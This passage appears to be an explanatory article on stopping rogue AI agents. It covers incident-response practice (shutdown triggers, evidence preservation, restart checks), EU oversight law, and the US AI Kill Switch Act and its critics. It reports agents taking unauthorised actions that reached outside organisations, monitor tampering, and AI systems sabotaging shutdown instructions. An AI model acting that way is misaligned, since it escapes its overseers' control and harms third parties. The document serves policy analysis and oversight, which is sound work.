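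According to The Vanguard USA, organisations should have shutdown policies for unintended activity, control failures, and monitors that go down or show signs of tampering. The last trigger is fail-closed, and the agencies want the affected runs to shut down automatically. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* reports that operators should also pause similar agents, depending on the incident's severity. A flaw in one agent's restrictions probably exists in its copies.

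After a stop, the organisation should preserve the evidence it needs to investigate:

- the model's weights (the numerical values set by training) and intermediate checkpoints;
- the environment in which the agent ran;
- time-stamped logs that nobody can quietly alter, covering the network, the agent's reasoning and its tool calls;
- actions and tool calls that the controls rejected.

Rejected calls are worth saving because they may show what the agent tried before one succeeded. Saving these records can conflict with privacy, since the logs may contain customers' data. MeriTalk reports that participants at NIST's May workshop raised the same concern. But an agent may act differently when staff run it again under similar conditions, so the original record may be the only good evidence of what happened.

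Before restarting the system, staff should rebuild it from verified copies and fix or report the weaknesses the agent exploited. They should check that monitors, logs, network limits, permissions and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also test whether the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. A successful replay shows that the new controls catch the route the agent took, but it is a single trial and gives little evidence about other routes. After these checks, senior leaders have to be satisfied with the remaining risk, and the organisation records the decision.

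For incidents during training, the agencies recommend recovering in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect. Simply penalising every run that a monitor flagged could make the behaviour harder to detect.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticises the practices for neglecting the outside organisations that agents affect. It counts roughly 30 disclosed cases of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation at four AI companies between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or testing an agent at the time, so the practices were not written mainly for them. The article also objects that the monitoring practice covers the model, harness, host machine and network but omits the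 accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts.

The practices call for AI companies to notify affected parties, as the article acknowledges, but notice can come too late to be useful. OpenAI told Australia about the access to the health portal 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. An organisation that keeps logs for 90 days, which is typical according to the article, would have had six days left to save its records in the first case and none in the second. It could also have had to revoke some credentials itself, because the practices call for the AI company to revoke only those it controls. NIST plans further guidance on incidents involving agents, but its road map sets no deadlines, according to MeriTalk.

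### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some forms of human override for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, which includes understanding its limits, disregarding or reversing its output, and halting it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign this oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

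Article 14 also requires at least two qualified people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028. An agent that only pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk, so its deployer may never have a duty under Article 14.

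The EU's Machinery Regulation takes effect sooner, on 20 January 2027. It covers machines that learn, whose control systems it describes as having "self-evolving behaviour". Such a system must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data on its safety decisions, and that data must remain available for a year. An outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning in this way before the manufacturer can sell them.

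### The American bills

No U.S. federal law requires AI companies to have a stop mechanism. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would create that requirement. Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. The Department of Homeland Security would then have 90 days to write the rules, so the requirement could not take effect before about spring 2027.

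The Democrats won both chambers in November, but that does not guarantee a law next year. Before the election, President Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earns at least $500 million a year from them. The department could issue an emergency order after a "covered incident", such as an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, or unintended behaviour that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage. The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that the government would have no switch of its own. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

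The bill does not count incidents during structured testing. The July incident, which came days before the bill, began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

Lieu argues that the June directive left the government no option between doing nothing and a full shutdown, and he says his bill requires companies to be able to throttle their models. The bill's text is weaker on throttling. It requires companies to be able to stop a system and suspend individual users, but the department only has to *consider* requiring milder system-wide measures.

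| Measure | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the system down | No specific duty | Department must consider requiring it |
| Disable one capability | No specific duty | Department must consider requiring it |
| Suspend one user or account | No specific duty | Company must be able to |
| Suspend the whole system | Deployer must stop using it if it appears to present a risk | Department must consider requiring it |
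| Stop or shut down | System must be able to halt in a safe state | Company must be able to |
| Switch to a backup | One optional way to make a system robust | Department must consider requiring it |

The department could close the gap in its rules. Otherwise, a company could comply by giving most of its customers a switch with only "on" and "off" settings.

Other bills would assign authority differently. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This power could extend to models still in the laboratory. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST develop standards for controlling agents. ITPro reports that the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act on 16 September,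 and that a Republican congressman introduced a House bill of the same name eight days later.

### Objections to kill switches

Several critics say such a switch is impractical. Axios points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single point from which to shut them down. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI is now in phones, laptops and data centres, and someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down.

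This is a good argument against a switch for all AI, but the bill would only require each company to stop systems that it offers to others. A company that runs its model on its own servers can refuse requests there, as OpenAI's Control Room does for research. The objection is much stronger for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can stop its own service but not the copies on other people's machines.

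The other main objection is that a shutdown would disrupt everyone who depends on the model. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a switch could cause economic harm if officials used it too aggressively or without clear standards. If 10,000 businesses each lost £2,000 a day without their agents, a five-day shutdown would cost them £100 million, more than the $100 million of damage that counts as a covered incident under the bill. Deployers can reduce the loss by keeping a second supplier or a manual procedure ready, though smaller companies are less likely to have either.

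The cost also depends on how long an order lasts, and the bill has few rules on that. A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The department then has five days to decide, and if it doesn't answer, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court. The bill doesn't set out what a company must prove before it can turn its system back on. The department could list in each order the checks that would end it, such as a replay of the incident against the repaired controls.
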